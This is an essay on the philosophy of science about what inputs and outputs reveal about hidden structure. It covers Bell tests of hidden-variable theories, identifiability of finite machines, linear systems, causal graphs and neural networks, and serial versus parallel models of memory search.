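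Bohm's theory may not be fully equivalent to standard quantum mechanics. Wallace (2022) argues in *The sky is blue, and other reasons quantum mechanics is not underdetermined* that nobody has successfully extended Bohm's theory or GRW to interacting quantum fields. Physicists need field theory to explain many results, including how air scatters sunlight and makes the sky blue. Wallace concludes that the evidence favours the unmodified theory, for which he adopts Everett's many-worlds interpretation. His argument is a strong objection to the claim that Bohm's theory already matches every success of quantum physics, but it concerns only what Bohmians have achieved so far. It also doesn't help to choose between many worlds and other interpretations of the unmodified equations.

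### Bell's inequality

In Bohm's theory, the velocity of one entangled particle can depend on what happens to the other at that same moment, however far away it is. Two particles are entangled when they share a wave function that can't be divided into a separate part for each. Bell wondered whether every hidden-variable theory must have this feature, and in 1964 he proved that it must, given some assumptions. In 1969 John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published a version of his theorem that is easier to test, known as CHSH after their initials.

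Imagine two boxes, A and B, in different laboratories. In each trial, a source sends one particle to each box. Each box then receives a randomly chosen input, 0 or 1, and produces an output, +1 or −1. Let A₀ be the output that box A would give for input 0, and define A₁, B₀ and B₁ in the same way.

Suppose the particles leave the source in a hidden state, λ, that fixes all four of these values. Suppose also that the theory is local, so that no influence travels faster than light. If the boxes are far enough apart, A's output then can't depend on B's input. Consider this sum:

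A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁ = A₀(B₀ + B₁) + A₁(B₀ − B₁)

If B₀ and B₁ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. Either way, the sum is 2 or −2 in every trial, so its average can't be more than 2.

We can't measure the whole sum in one trial, because each box receives only one input. But if the inputs are independent of λ, the trials with any particular pair of inputs are a fair sample of the hidden states. We can then estimate each term from the trials with the matching inputs. If E(*a*, *b*) is the average product of the outputs when A receives *a* and B receives *b*, then:

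S = E(0,0) + E(0,1) + E(1,0) − E(1,1) ≤ 2

If λ fixes only the probability of each output, the sum still can't exceed 2, because we can replace A₀ and the other values with their averages for that λ, which lie between −1 and 1.

Quantum mechanics predicts a higher value for some pairs of entangled electrons. Measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives one of two results, labelled +1 and −1. For a pair in the singlet state, the average product of the results is −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two measurement directions. Let box A measure at 0° for input 0 and 90° for input 1, and let box B measure at 225° for input 0 and 135° for input 1.

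| Inputs (A, B) | Angle between directions | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 135° | 0.707 |
| 0, 1 | 135° | 0.707 |
| 1, 0 | 135° | 0.707 |
| 1, 1 | 45° | −0.707 |

S is therefore 4 × 0.707, or 2√2, which is about 2.83. This is the most that quantum mechanics allows for any state and any choice of measurements.

The gap is easier to picture as a game. A trial is a win if the boxes' outputs match, except when both inputs are 1, when the outputs must differ. If all four pairs of inputs are equally common, local boxes can win at most 75% of trials, whatever their design. Entangled electrons can win about 85%.

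### An experiment in Delft

Early tests found violations of Bell's inequality but left loopholes. *Tackling Loopholes in Experimental Tests of Bell's Inequality* (2020) explains that a local theory could account for the results if a signal could pass between the two sides during a trial. Detectors also missed many particles. If a particle's hidden state affects whether the detector registers it, the recorded trials may violate the inequality even though the full set wouldn't.

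In 2015 Hensen, Bernien and colleagues at Delft University of Technology closed both loopholes in one experiment, reported in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*. They used an electron in each of two diamonds 1,280 metres apart. They made each electron emit a photon entangled with its spin, and sent both photons through optical fibre to a station between the laboratories. A particular pattern of detections there showed that the two electrons were now entangled, although they had never interacted.

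A trial counted only after this signal. Because the signal didn't depend on the spin measurements, the physicists could use every trial it marked without discarding any for lack of an output. Only about six attempts in a billion succeeded, so the experiment produced a few trials an hour.

Light takes 4.27 microseconds to cover 1,280 metres, so each side had to choose its input and finish its measurement within that time. Choosing a random input and preparing the measurement took up to 0.48 microseconds, and reading the spin took 3.7. That left a margin of 0.09 microseconds.

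In 245 trials over 220 hours, S was 2.42, with a standard error of 0.20. Hensen and colleagues calculated that a local theory would have at most a 3.9% chance of producing a violation this large, even if the boxes' outputs could depend on earlier trials. That evidence isn't overwhelming, but *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (Hensen, Kalb and colleagues, 2016) reports a second run that gave 2.35, and the two runs together gave 2.38, with an error of 0.14. Two other groups published loophole-free violations in 2015, and *Loophole-free Bell inequality violation with superconducting circuits* (Storz, Schär and colleagues, 2023) reports one in a quite different kind of system.

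These experiments count against every theory that meets Bell's assumptions, including those nobody has thought of, because the proof assumes nothing about λ except how it relates to the inputs and outputs. Kyle Stanford's worry about unconceived alternatives therefore does not apply here.

### Giving up an assumption

To keep a hidden-variable theory, we have to reject one of the assumptions behind Bell inequalities. Bohm's theory is nonlocal, and Gisin (2018) notes in *Why Bohmian Mechanics?* that it predicts violations of these inequalities. In the theory, changing the measurement on one side immediately affects how the distant particle moves. People can't use this to send messages, because they can't know or control the particles' positions well enough. But the theory still fits badly with special relativity, in which distant events have no absolute order in time.

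The other option is to deny that the inputs are independent of λ. Suppose the hidden state of each pair matches the inputs that the boxes are about to receive. The source could then send particles that give +1 and −1 when both inputs will be 1, and +1 and +1 otherwise. S would be 4, although nothing travelled faster than light. If 71% of the pairs worked like this and the rest gave random outputs, S would be about 2.83, as in quantum mechanics.

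Physicists have tried to make a match between hidden variables and measurement settings less plausible. In the Big Bell Test of November 2016, which *The road of quantum entanglement* (2026) describes, about 100,000 volunteers around the world supplied the choices for 13 experiments. But an event in the distant past could in principle have influenced both the volunteers and the particles. *Postselection-loophole-free Bell test under strict spacetime constraints* (2026), which reports a recent experiment, states the remaining assumption: any hidden variable that can affect the settings must arise no earlier than the particles.

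No experiment can rule out a link between the particles and the choice of measurements if that link was set up early enough. I don't think this makes the idea a serious rival, because it requires the outputs of random number generators and the choices of thousands of strangers to be linked to particles in just the way that imitates quantum mechanics. Anyone who accepts that would also have reason to wonder whether the coin tosses in a drug trial are linked to which patients were going to recover anyway.

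The derivation also assumes that each measurement has one definite result. On the many-worlds interpretation, measurements don't have single results, so Bell's argument doesn't show that the interpretation is non-local. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that any account with a single world must be non-local, with or without hidden variables. Many physicists, including the Delft group, instead describe the result as a refutation of "local realism". The probabilistic version of the proof shows that denying that results are fixed in advance isn't enough to save locality, though that phrase can suggest it is.

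### A test of Bohm's theory with tunnelling particles

In 2025 Violetta Sharoglazova and colleagues at the University of Twente published an experiment in *Nature* that they presented as a challenge to Bohm's theory. They trapped photons between mirrors so that they behaved like particles with mass, and sent them along a channel towards a step in energy. A classical particle with too little energy would bounce off the step, but a quantum particle can tunnel a short way in, where its wave function decays exponentially with distance.

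A second channel ran alongside the first from the step onwards, and photons leaked into it at a known rate. The physicists used this leakage as a clock. For photons travelling at speed *v*, with a coupling of strength *J* between the channels, the fraction in the second channel at a short distance *x* past the step should be about (*Jx*/*v*)². A quarter of the expected fraction would mean the photons were moving twice as fast.

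For photons with enough energy to pass over the step, the speeds agreed with Bohm's guidance equation. For tunnelling photons, the clock gave speeds of thousands of kilometres per second, but the Bohmian velocity was close to zero. The guidance equation implies hardly any motion inside the step because the phase of the wave function hardly changes from place to place there. The same thing happens to the electron in an undisturbed hydrogen atom, and *On a Common Misconception Regarding the de Broglie–Bohm Theory* reports that Einstein discussed a similar example in 1953.

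The abstract of *Comment on "Energy-speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics"* (Drezet, Lazarovici and Nabet, 2025) reads in full, "No, it does not." The experimenters calculated their speeds from the fraction of photons in each channel, which depends only on |ψ|². Bohm's theory predicts the same |ψ|² as standard quantum mechanics, so it predicts the same fractions and the same "speeds". Drezet and colleagues also calculate that light leaking out through the mirrors gives the photons a Bohmian velocity of about 30 kilometres per second, far below the roughly 2,000 that the clock gave.

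Beck, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Velocity of a Quantum Particle in a Classically Forbidden Region*, attribute the gap to the assumption behind the clock that the time photons take to cross between channels depends only on the coupling. They argue that this assumption fails for tunnelling photons even in standard quantum mechanics, because motion across the channels becomes entangled with motion along them.

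Klaers and colleagues, who include the lead author of the experiment, accept that Bohm's theory predicts the right fractions but dispute whether the guidance equation describes how the particles really move. They reply to Beck's group that the leakage begins in the same way in both cases, so a clock that works above the step should also work inside it. They also construct a different theory of particle paths for a simplified version of the step, in which photons enter the step at high speed, turn round at random points and come back. Equal numbers move in each direction, so there is no net flow, and the density is the same as in Bohm's theory.

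I think this alternative weakens their challenge. If photons that dart in and out would produce the same density as photons that barely move, we can't tell from the density which they do. Inferring a speed from it requires an auxiliary assumption about how the clock works, which a Bohmian can reject without contradicting any of the data. But the Twente group is right that the guidance equation is an extra postulate, and Bohmians have no measurement that distinguishes it from its rivals.

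### What physicists believe

*Nature* also surveyed researchers on quantum mechanics in 2025. It emailed more than 15,000 people and received just over 1,100 responses, so the results may not represent the whole field. Gibney reports that 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, a family of views that originated with Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg and hold that particles have no definite properties until someone measures them. Another 17% preferred views in which quantum mechanics describes only information, 15% chose many worlds, 7% Bohm's theory and 4% spontaneous collapse. Only 24% thought their favoured interpretation was correct. The others considered it merely adequate, or useful in some circumstances.

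When asked about the wave function, 47% called it a useful tool, 8% thought it described subjective beliefs about results, and 36% thought it represented something real. Physicists lean towards realism in surveys about science in general, so many of them may be realists about electrons and instrumentalists about the wave function. This combination is reasonable because all the main interpretations include electrons in some form but disagree about what the wave function is.

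The survey also asked whether an unobserved electron passes through both slits, and 48% answered that the question was meaningless. Physicists have wrongly dismissed such questions before. In a 1954 letter, Wolfgang Pauli compared asking whether something exists when nobody can know anything about it to asking how many angels can sit on the point of a needle. He was writing about Einstein's belief that particles have definite properties before anyone measures them. Ten years later, Bell showed that experiments could test a local version of that belief.

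## What inputs and outputs reveal about the inside of a machine

Given a few assumptions, Bell's theorem rules out a class of hidden mechanisms from inputs and outputs alone. For certain more ordinary machines, mathematicians have proved that inputs and outputs also determine much of the hidden structure. Each of these results depends on a model class, which is the set of structures an investigator is willing to consider. A structure is *identifiable* if the data and the model class together leave only one candidate, or several that differ only by harmless relabelling.

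### Finite machines

A finite machine has a limited number of internal states. Its present state and the next input determine its next state, and each state has an output. Suppose a button turns a lamp on and off. A machine with two states could do this by switching between them at each press. A machine with four states could do the same by counting presses from 0 to 3, starting again at 0, and lighting the lamp when the count is odd. The two machines are behaviourally equivalent, so nobody could distinguish them by pressing the button and watching the lamp.

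In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore proved that, among all the machines that behave like a given one, exactly one has the fewest states, ignoring differences in how the states are named. His theorem covers machines in which some sequence of inputs leads from any state to any other.

In 1957 and 1958, John Myhill and Anil Nerode published closely related results on how to find a machine's states from its behaviour. Two histories of presses are equivalent if the lamp would respond in the same way to any further presses after either one, as it would after two presses or four. All histories with an even number of presses therefore fall into one class and all those with an odd number into another, and the smallest machine that behaves this way has one state for each class.

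We therefore know that any machine that behaves like the lamp, however complicated, must be in different internal states after odd and even numbers of presses. We don't learn whether it records this difference with a gear, a magnet or a voltage.

To apply these theorems, we have to know how the lamp would respond to every possible sequence of presses. Moore also proved that no finite experiment on a completely unknown machine can establish this. A lamp that has alternated for a thousand presses might contain a counter that turns it off for good on the next press. Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, explains that finite observations can put a lower limit on the number of states but never an upper one. Scientists can still work with a model that has only the states they have found, but observation alone can't justify assuming the model is complete.

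A finite experiment can be enough if we know from some other source an upper limit on the number of states. Suppose the machine has at most ten states and the lamp alternates through ten presses. Counting the start, we have seen the lamp at 11 moments, so the machine was in the same state at two of them. From then on it can only repeat what it did between those two moments, so the lamp will alternate forever. This rules out the counter that stops the lamp after a thousand presses, but not the machine that counts to four. If we knew the machine had no more than two states, we would know its whole structure.

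Even when we know that a machine has at most a few states, the experiment needed to identify its structure may be impractical. A lock that opens when someone enters the right six digits in a row needs only seven states, but finding the combination could take about a million key presses.

### Linear systems

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, answered the same question for linear systems. If such a system starts at rest, doubling the input doubles the output, and the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each. Many electrical circuits behave approximately like this. When the system's properties don't change over time, its equations are:

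dx/dt = *F*x + *G*u  and  y = *H*x

Here u is the list of inputs, y is the list of outputs, and x is a list of internal quantities that nobody measures directly. The matrices *F*, *G* and *H* describe how the internal quantities affect each other, how the inputs affect them, and how they produce the outputs. The data are the system's impulse responses, which we get by starting with the system at rest, applying a very short pulse to each input in turn, and recording the outputs.

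Kalman proved that every linear system divides into four parts, according to whether the inputs can affect a part and whether that part affects the outputs. The impulse responses determine only the part that meets both conditions, and the other three have no effect on them. Kalman noticed that Moore's theorem about the smallest machine expresses the same idea in a different mathematical setting.

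One of Kalman's examples is a circuit that contains a coil and a capacitor. If their values match in the right way and the circuit starts at rest, it draws exactly the same current as a single resistor, whatever voltage we apply. A difference between the coil and the capacitor left over from earlier use would produce an extra current for a while, which would distinguish the circuit from a resistor, but we could not create that difference through the input.

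A part that leaves no trace can still be dangerous. In another of Kalman's examples, the output after a pulse is

y(*t*) = (e^(−*t*) − e^(−3*t*)) / 2

which rises and then fades away. The system also contains a part that grows in proportion to e^(2*t*) but doesn't affect the output. After ten units of time, any disturbance to this part will have grown almost 500 million times. Kalman pointed out that an analogue computer, which represents quantities by voltages, could contain such a part without anyone noticing. The voltage would eventually become too large for the components to respond linearly, and the computer would stop working.

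Even the part that the data determine is fixed only up to a change of coordinates. If we replace x with *T*x, where *T* is any invertible matrix, and replace *F*, *G* and *H* with *TFT*⁻¹, *TG* and *HT*⁻¹, the outputs stay the same.

Two machines related by this change of coordinates can be physically different. We could produce the output above by pouring a litre of water into a leaky tank that drains into a second tank, which drains three times as fast, and measuring the water in the second tank. We could also pour a litre into each of two separate tanks that drain at the same two rates, and have a meter show half the difference between their volumes. We can infer from the impulse response that there are two internal quantities and how fast each fades, but not whether a pipe joins the tanks.

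### Causal graphs

Statisticians often have to work with data they collected only by observing, without choosing any inputs. A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Suppose the model class consists of causal graphs without loops, in which no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones. The data are the statistical relationships among three variables, X, Y and Z.

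If X affects Y and Y affects Z, then X and Z vary together, but once we know Y, learning X tells us nothing more about Z. The same holds if the arrows run the other way, or if Y is a common cause of X and Z. Bayes' theorem explains why, because it lets us write the same probabilities in three ways:

P(x) P(y | x) P(z | y) = P(z) P(y | z) P(x | y) = P(y) P(x | y) P(z | y)

Each expression corresponds to one of the graphs. Whichever is correct, the other two can match the data exactly, however large the sample.

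If X and Z both affect Y, the pattern is different. Suppose a house has a 10% chance of a burglary and an independent 10% chance of a fire, and an alarm sounds if either happens. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a fire is 53%. If we then learn that there was no burglary, that probability rises to 100%. Burglary and fire are independent, but they become dependent once we know that the alarm has sounded.

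| Graph | Are X and Z related? | Are they related once we know Y? | What changes if we set Y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Yes | No | Z |
| X ← Y ← Z | Yes | No | X |
| X ← Y → Z | Yes | No | X and Z |
| X → Y ← Z | No | Yes | Neither |

Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved a general version of this result in 1990. Two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they have the same connections, ignoring direction, and the same places where arrows from two unconnected causes meet. We can separate graphs that agree on both by intervening. Setting Y from outside removes the influence of its usual causes, so anything that changes as a result must be an effect of Y. In the table, a single intervention on Y distinguishes all four graphs.

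Inferring a graph from the data also requires assuming that the effects of different causes don't cancel out exactly. A good thermostat breaks this assumption. It runs the heating more on cold days and keeps the room at 20 °C, so the records show no relationship between heating and room temperature, although the heating strongly affects the temperature.

In *Position*, McCormick (2026) argues that science in general needs such assumptions to infer mechanisms. Gregor Mendel could observe only pea plants' traits, such as seed shape and colour, yet he inferred discrete hereditary factors from them. McCormick attributes this to Mendel's controlled matings, well-chosen traits and narrow range of hypotheses, as well as favourable biology.

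### Neural networks

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a number called a bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. Its output then goes to the next layer. So many weights contribute to each final output that working backwards to any one of them may seem hopeless.

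The mathematician Charles Fefferman proved that, for a neural network whose activation function is the S-shaped curve tanh, someone who knew the output for every possible input could in principle work out the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and all the weights and biases. Only two ambiguities would remain, because the outputs stay the same if we reorder the neurons within a hidden layer, or if we reverse the sign of a hidden neuron's bias and of every weight into and out of it. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel) outlines the proof, and *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (Fefferman, 1994) gives it in full.

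The theorem requires some conditions, such as having no zero weights, but randomly chosen weights will almost certainly meet them. The proof works by extending the network's output to complex numbers. Tanh then becomes infinite at evenly spaced points, whose positions determine the weights and biases of the first layer up to sign. The points where a later layer becomes infinite crowd around those of the layer before, in a pattern that determines the later weights. The method is hard to use in practice because extending a function to complex numbers greatly magnifies small errors in its measured values.

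*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) gives a more practical method for networks that use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The method uses the fact that the network's output changes slope only where some neuron switches on or off. If the network has two inputs, we can picture these places as lines on a map.

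1. We test inputs along many straight paths across the map and find the points where the slope of the output changes.
2. We fit a straight line near each point and check whether the slope also changes far away along the same line. If it does, the line belongs to a neuron in the first layer, and its equation gives the neuron's weights and bias up to a common factor.
3. The lines of later neurons bend where they cross those of earlier neurons. The size of each bend reveals the weight between the two neurons.

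The common factor remains unknown because we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the output. For example, 2 × ReLU(3x − 6) and 3 × ReLU(2x − 4) are both zero until x reaches 2, and then rise with a slope of 6.

Rolnick and Körding accurately recovered the first layer of small networks, including some that they had trained to recognise handwritten digits. They also recovered most of the second layer in networks with two hidden layers. Adding random noise to the outputs would defeat the method. Some weights are impossible to recover because they don't affect the output. For instance, if one neuron is always off when another is on, slightly changing the weight between them makes no difference.

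In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has a region of weights that the outputs determine, up to reordering and rescaling. But they also found a region where the weights can vary without affecting the outputs, even though no smaller version of the network could compute the same function. So the smallest ReLU network for a task need not be unique, unlike the smallest finite machine.

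Whether we can recover a network's weights depends heavily on its activation function. According to *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (2026), almost any polynomial activation of high enough degree makes the weights of a network without biases identifiable, up to reordering, as long as no neuron is inactive or duplicates another. Without an activation function, a network with two layers of weights computes *W*₂*W*₁x, so its output depends only on the product of the two matrices. For example, single weights of 2 and 3 give the same output as 1 and 6. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that the weights of such a network, and the activity of its hidden neurons, can drift continuously while its outputs stay the same.

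Recovering every weight of a trained network wouldn't settle how it does its task, because people who can read all the weights may explain the network in different ways.

### Running time and size as evidence

A computer program can produce the same outputs in many ways. Insertion sort arranges a list of numbers by taking them one at a time and putting each in its place among those already sorted. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the results. Both return the same sorted list, so the output doesn't reveal which one a program uses.

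Insertion sort and merge sort produce the same sorted list, but their running times can distinguish them. For 1,000 numbers in random order, insertion sort makes about 250,000 comparisons on average, while merge sort makes fewer than 9,000. Doubling the length of the list roughly quadruples the number of comparisons for insertion sort but only slightly more than doubles it for merge sort. If the list is already in order, insertion sort needs 999 comparisons, so a program that suddenly becomes much faster on sorted lists is probably not using plain merge sort.

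As with the button box, a short delay is better evidence than a long one, because a programmer can add a delay to make merge sort as slow as insertion sort but can't remove the comparisons that insertion sort needs. A program that sorts a million shuffled numbers in one second on an ordinary computer is not using insertion sort, which would need about 250 billion comparisons.

A program's size can be even more informative. Suppose a program adds pairs of ten-digit numbers. A lookup table of every answer would need about 10²⁰ entries and fill hundreds of millions of one-terabyte disks. A one-megabyte program has room for fewer than 250,000 answers. The chance that a randomly chosen sum is among them is about one in 400 trillion, and the chance of guessing the answer is at most about one in ten billion. If a program that small gets even one random sum right, it is almost certainly calculating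 the answer.

We still wouldn't know how the program calculates. It might add one digit at a time, as children learn to at school, or convert the numbers to binary first. It might also look up sums in a small table, since a table for adding three-digit blocks needs at most a million entries. The argument also assumes that the program can't send the question to a larger computer.

### What can justify the assumptions

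In all these cases, behaviour determines structure only in combination with a model class.

| Model class | Data | What they determine | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite machines | Responses to all input sequences | The smallest machine | Any redundant states |
| Linear systems | Impulse responses | The part that inputs reach and outputs show | Its coordinates, and all the other parts |
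| Causal graphs with no hidden common causes | Independences | Which variables have a direct connection | The direction of some arrows |
| Suitable ReLU networks | Outputs for chosen inputs | Weights and biases | The order and scale of neurons |
| Programs of limited size | Outputs and running times | That some methods are impossible | Which of the others the program uses |

If the assumption about the model class is false, the method may give a precise answer about something that doesn't exist. For example, a program could reproduce the outputs of a ReLU network by storing a list of its flat regions and the formula for each. The program would contain no neurons, but the method for recovering ReLU networks would still return weights for them.

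Miyake (2022), in *Underdetermination, Black Boxes, and Measurement*, calls inferring a system's internal structure from its inputs and outputs "black box measurement". For Miyake, the main philosophical problem is how to justify the assumptions that make this inference possible.

Sometimes we can test an assumption against the data. If a system is linear, its response to two pulses together must equal the sum of its responses to each. If it is a ReLU network, a graph of its output must have straight stretches separated by sharp changes of slope. Passing such a test supports the assumption, but only over the range we have tried. The analogue computer with the hidden growing part would pass every test of linearity until shortly before it failed.

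Such tests cannot check other assumptions. Moore's theorem implies that no finite experiment from outside could confirm a limit on the number of states. Fields adds that no finite record can prove all the observations came from the same system. For example, someone with only a Geiger counter would get the same reading from a cobalt source one metre away as from a caesium source four times as strong at two metres, and wouldn't notice if somebody swapped them.

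Physics limits the number of states, since a small box can hold only so much memory, but the limit is too high to test. One kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, and nobody can press a button that many times. We are confident that an ordinary lamp will go on alternating because we know how people make lamps. This is good evidence, but it comes from outside the experiment, and it is much weaker for a machine that somebody may have designed to deceive us or for a natural system that nobody designed.

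Independent measurements can help us infer the hidden structure of natural systems. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, one of Miyake's case studies is how twentieth-century seismologists investigated the Earth's interior. Seismologists can use earthquake waves that reach the surface to work out how fast the waves travelled at different depths, but they need an assumption about the material to work out its density. In 1923 Erskine Williamson and Leason Adams calculated how dense the Earth would be if it consisted of ordinary rock that became denser with depth only because of the pressure. The result was too low, because the Earth's pull on other bodies implies an average density about 5.5 times that of water, whatever the Earth is made of. Williamson and Adams concluded that the assumption was false and that the interior must contain a heavier material, probably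 iron.

Checks like this one rely on further assumptions, in this case about gravity and how rock compresses, and an instrumentalist can object to them on that ground. But methods can differ in their assumptions, so agreement between methods can support them all, as it did for atoms.

Even when we can't justify enough assumptions to identify the whole structure, we may be able to answer particular questions about it. McCormick counts a question as identified if it has the same answer under every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions. For example, if X and Z are related but become unrelated once we know Y, three graphs remain possible, and we can't tell whether X affects Z. But in all three, changing X would not change Z if we held Y fixed.

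## Inferring mental processes from responses and response times

Early psychologists relied heavily on people's reports of their own thoughts. In 1913 John B. Watson rejected such reports as unscientific and declared that psychology's goal was to predict and control behaviour. Many American psychologists followed him. These behaviourists studied how people and animals respond to stimuli, and most declined to speculate about what happens between stimulus and response.

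B. F. Skinner, the best-known of the later behaviourists, gave an argument much like the theoretician's dilemma. If we deprive a rat of water, it becomes thirsty, and if it is thirsty, it drinks. Skinner thought psychologists could ignore the inner condition between the deprivation and the drinking, because a law that connects drinking directly with hours of deprivation would predict just as much. He didn't deny that the rat has such a condition.

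Some results were harder to explain without the middle step. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze every day. Rats that always found food at the end made steadily fewer wrong turns. Another group found no food until the eleventh day and improved only a little before then. Once they found food, their errors fell almost immediately to the level of the rats that had always found it. They had apparently already learned the maze without showing it.

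A rat that has wandered through the maze for ten days responds to food there differently from a newcomer, so the two rats must be in different internal states. The same is true of the lamp after odd and even numbers of presses. Skinner could accept this and leave the states to physiologists, but cognitive psychologists wanted to infer from behaviour how such states are organised and how they change when someone remembers or decides. Noam Chomsky strengthened their case in 1959 by pointing out that people constantly understand sentences they have never met, which is hard to explain by their past responses to particular sentences.

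### Sternberg's memory-search experiment

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, tried to find out how people check whether something is in their short-term memory. In each trial, a student saw between one and six different digits, one after another. A warning signal followed two seconds after the last digit, and then a test digit appeared. The student pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the series and another if it had not, as fast as possible while trying to avoid mistakes. The eight students pulled the wrong lever in only 1.3% of trials, so the informative measure was their response times.

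Each extra digit in memory added about 38 milliseconds to the average response time. The averages lay almost exactly on a straight line, from about 435 milliseconds for one digit to 625 for six. In a second experiment, the students kept the same digits in mind for a long run of trials, and the increase was again 38 milliseconds per digit. According to Corbin and Marquer (2023), in *Effect of a simple experimental control*, Sternberg in 1975 put the range of this increase at 35 to 45 milliseconds.

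Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, at about 26 comparisons per second. This is roughly four times as fast as people can say digits silently to themselves. So although the students reported rehearsing the digits silently, they can't have found the answer that way.

The search also seemed to continue after it found a match. If it stopped at the match, then with six digits to search, a "yes" response would need 3.5 comparisons on average, while a "no" would always need six. The line for "yes" responses would then be half as steep as the line for "no", but the two were about equally steep. Sternberg suggested that pausing after each comparison to check for a match might take longer than finishing the list.

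Sternberg also considered whether people might make all the comparisons at once. If every comparison took the same fixed time, the number of digits would not affect response time. If the times varied independently, longer lists would take longer, because people could answer "no" only after the slowest comparison finished, but each extra digit would add less time than the one before. For example, comparison times might average 38 milliseconds and follow an exponential distribution, meaning that an unfinished comparison is equally likely to finish in the next millisecond however long it has been running. The slowest of six would then take 93 milliseconds on average, compared with 228 for six comparisons in a row. Sternberg calculated the largest increase that any independent simultaneous process could produce, and the increase he had observed was larger.

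### A simultaneous search with the same response times

Sternberg's calculation assumes that checking one digit doesn't slow down the checking of another. In *A note on the identifiability of parallel and serial processes* (1971), James Townsend examined how far experiments can identify whether people check items simultaneously or one at a time. He and others found that simultaneous processes with limited capacity can produce Sternberg's straight line.

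Suppose the mind has a fixed capacity for making comparisons and divides it equally among all the unfinished ones. Let λ be the rate at which a single comparison with the full capacity finishes, so that it takes 1/λ, or 38 milliseconds, on average. If there are *n* digits in memory:

1. All *n* comparisons start together, each at a rate of λ/*n*. The rate at which any one of them finishes is *n* × λ/*n* = λ, so the first finishes after an exponential time that averages 1/λ.
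2. Its share of the capacity passes to the others. Each of the *n* − 1 remaining comparisons now runs at a rate of λ/(*n* − 1), so their combined rate is still λ.
3. The wait for the second comparison to finish is therefore another exponential time with the same average. It is independent of the first, because an exponential process has no memory of how long it has already run.
4. The same thing happens until no comparisons remain.

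The total is the sum of *n* independent exponential times, each averaging 1/λ. A search that makes one comparison after another, with the full capacity for each, gives the same sum. In both cases, the probability density of the total time *t* is:

f(*t*) = λⁿ *t*ⁿ⁻¹ e^(−λ*t*) / (*n* − 1)!

With four digits, the serial and parallel searches both take 152 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 76. Their full distributions are also identical, so running more trials would never distinguish them. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, call serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart".

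Many psychologists went on treating response times that rise in a straight line with the number of items as a sign of one-at-a-time processing, and some defended this as the simpler explanation. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, replies that this explanation isn't always simpler. With practice, people's response times in some search tasks become nearly independent of the number of items. If people processed the items simultaneously from the start, practice only has to increase their capacity, but if they began by processing them one at a time, practice has to replace one kind of process with another. Townsend also warns that researchers who agree to call a process serial for convenience soon come to believe that it is.

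As with computer programs, fast performance is more informative than slow performance. If response times hardly rise with the number of items, a one-at-a-time search is implausible, because each comparison would have to get faster in proportion to the length of the list. If response times do rise, the search could be either one-at-a-time or parallel.

### Slowing down one comparison at a time

Later experiments kept the number of items fixed and changed how long each comparison took. Suppose someone has to rule out two remembered items, and the experimenter can make either comparison fast (40 milliseconds) or slow (100 milliseconds). If the comparisons happen at the same time and neither affects the other, the person only has to wait for the slower one before responding.

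| First comparison | Second comparison | One after the other | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 80 | 40 |
| Fast | Slow | 140 | 100 |
| Slow | Fast | 140 | 100 |
| Slow | Slow | 200 | 100 |

When the comparisons happen one after the other, slowing the second always adds 60 milliseconds to the response time. When they happen at the same time, slowing the second adds 60 milliseconds if the first is fast but nothing if the first is already slow.

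Real comparison times vary from trial to trial, and averages throw away much of the information. In 1995 Townsend and Georgie Nozawa published a method that uses the whole distribution of response times. Let S(*t*) be the probability that the person has not yet responded at time *t*, with subscripts for whether the first and second comparisons are fast (f) or slow (s). The method calculates:

C(*t*) = [S_ss(*t*) − S_sf(*t*)] − [S_fs(*t*) − S_ff(*t*)]

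For two independent comparisons at once, the chance that both have finished is the product of the chances for each. If F₁ and F₂ are those chances at time *t*, the formula becomes:

C(*t*) = −(F₁,fast − F₁,slow)(F₂,fast − F₂,slow)

A fast comparison is always at least as likely as a slow one to have finished, so neither bracket is negative and C is never positive. When the comparisons run in sequence, C is first negative and then positive, and its negative and positive areas are equal. In the table's example, C is −1 between 80 and 140 milliseconds and +1 between 140 and 200. Neither prediction requires exponentially distributed times.

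Psychologists used this method in 2004 on a version of Sternberg's task. Five people memorised two nonsense words, such as NAM and SAV, and then said whether a test word was one of them. Memorised words that sounded like the test word took longer to rule out. One person's results had the one-at-a-time pattern throughout, and another's had the simultaneous pattern. The other three seemed to switch from one-at-a-time to simultaneous comparison when the delay before the test word increased from 0.7 to 2 seconds. An average over all five would have suggested that everyone made the comparisons one at a time.

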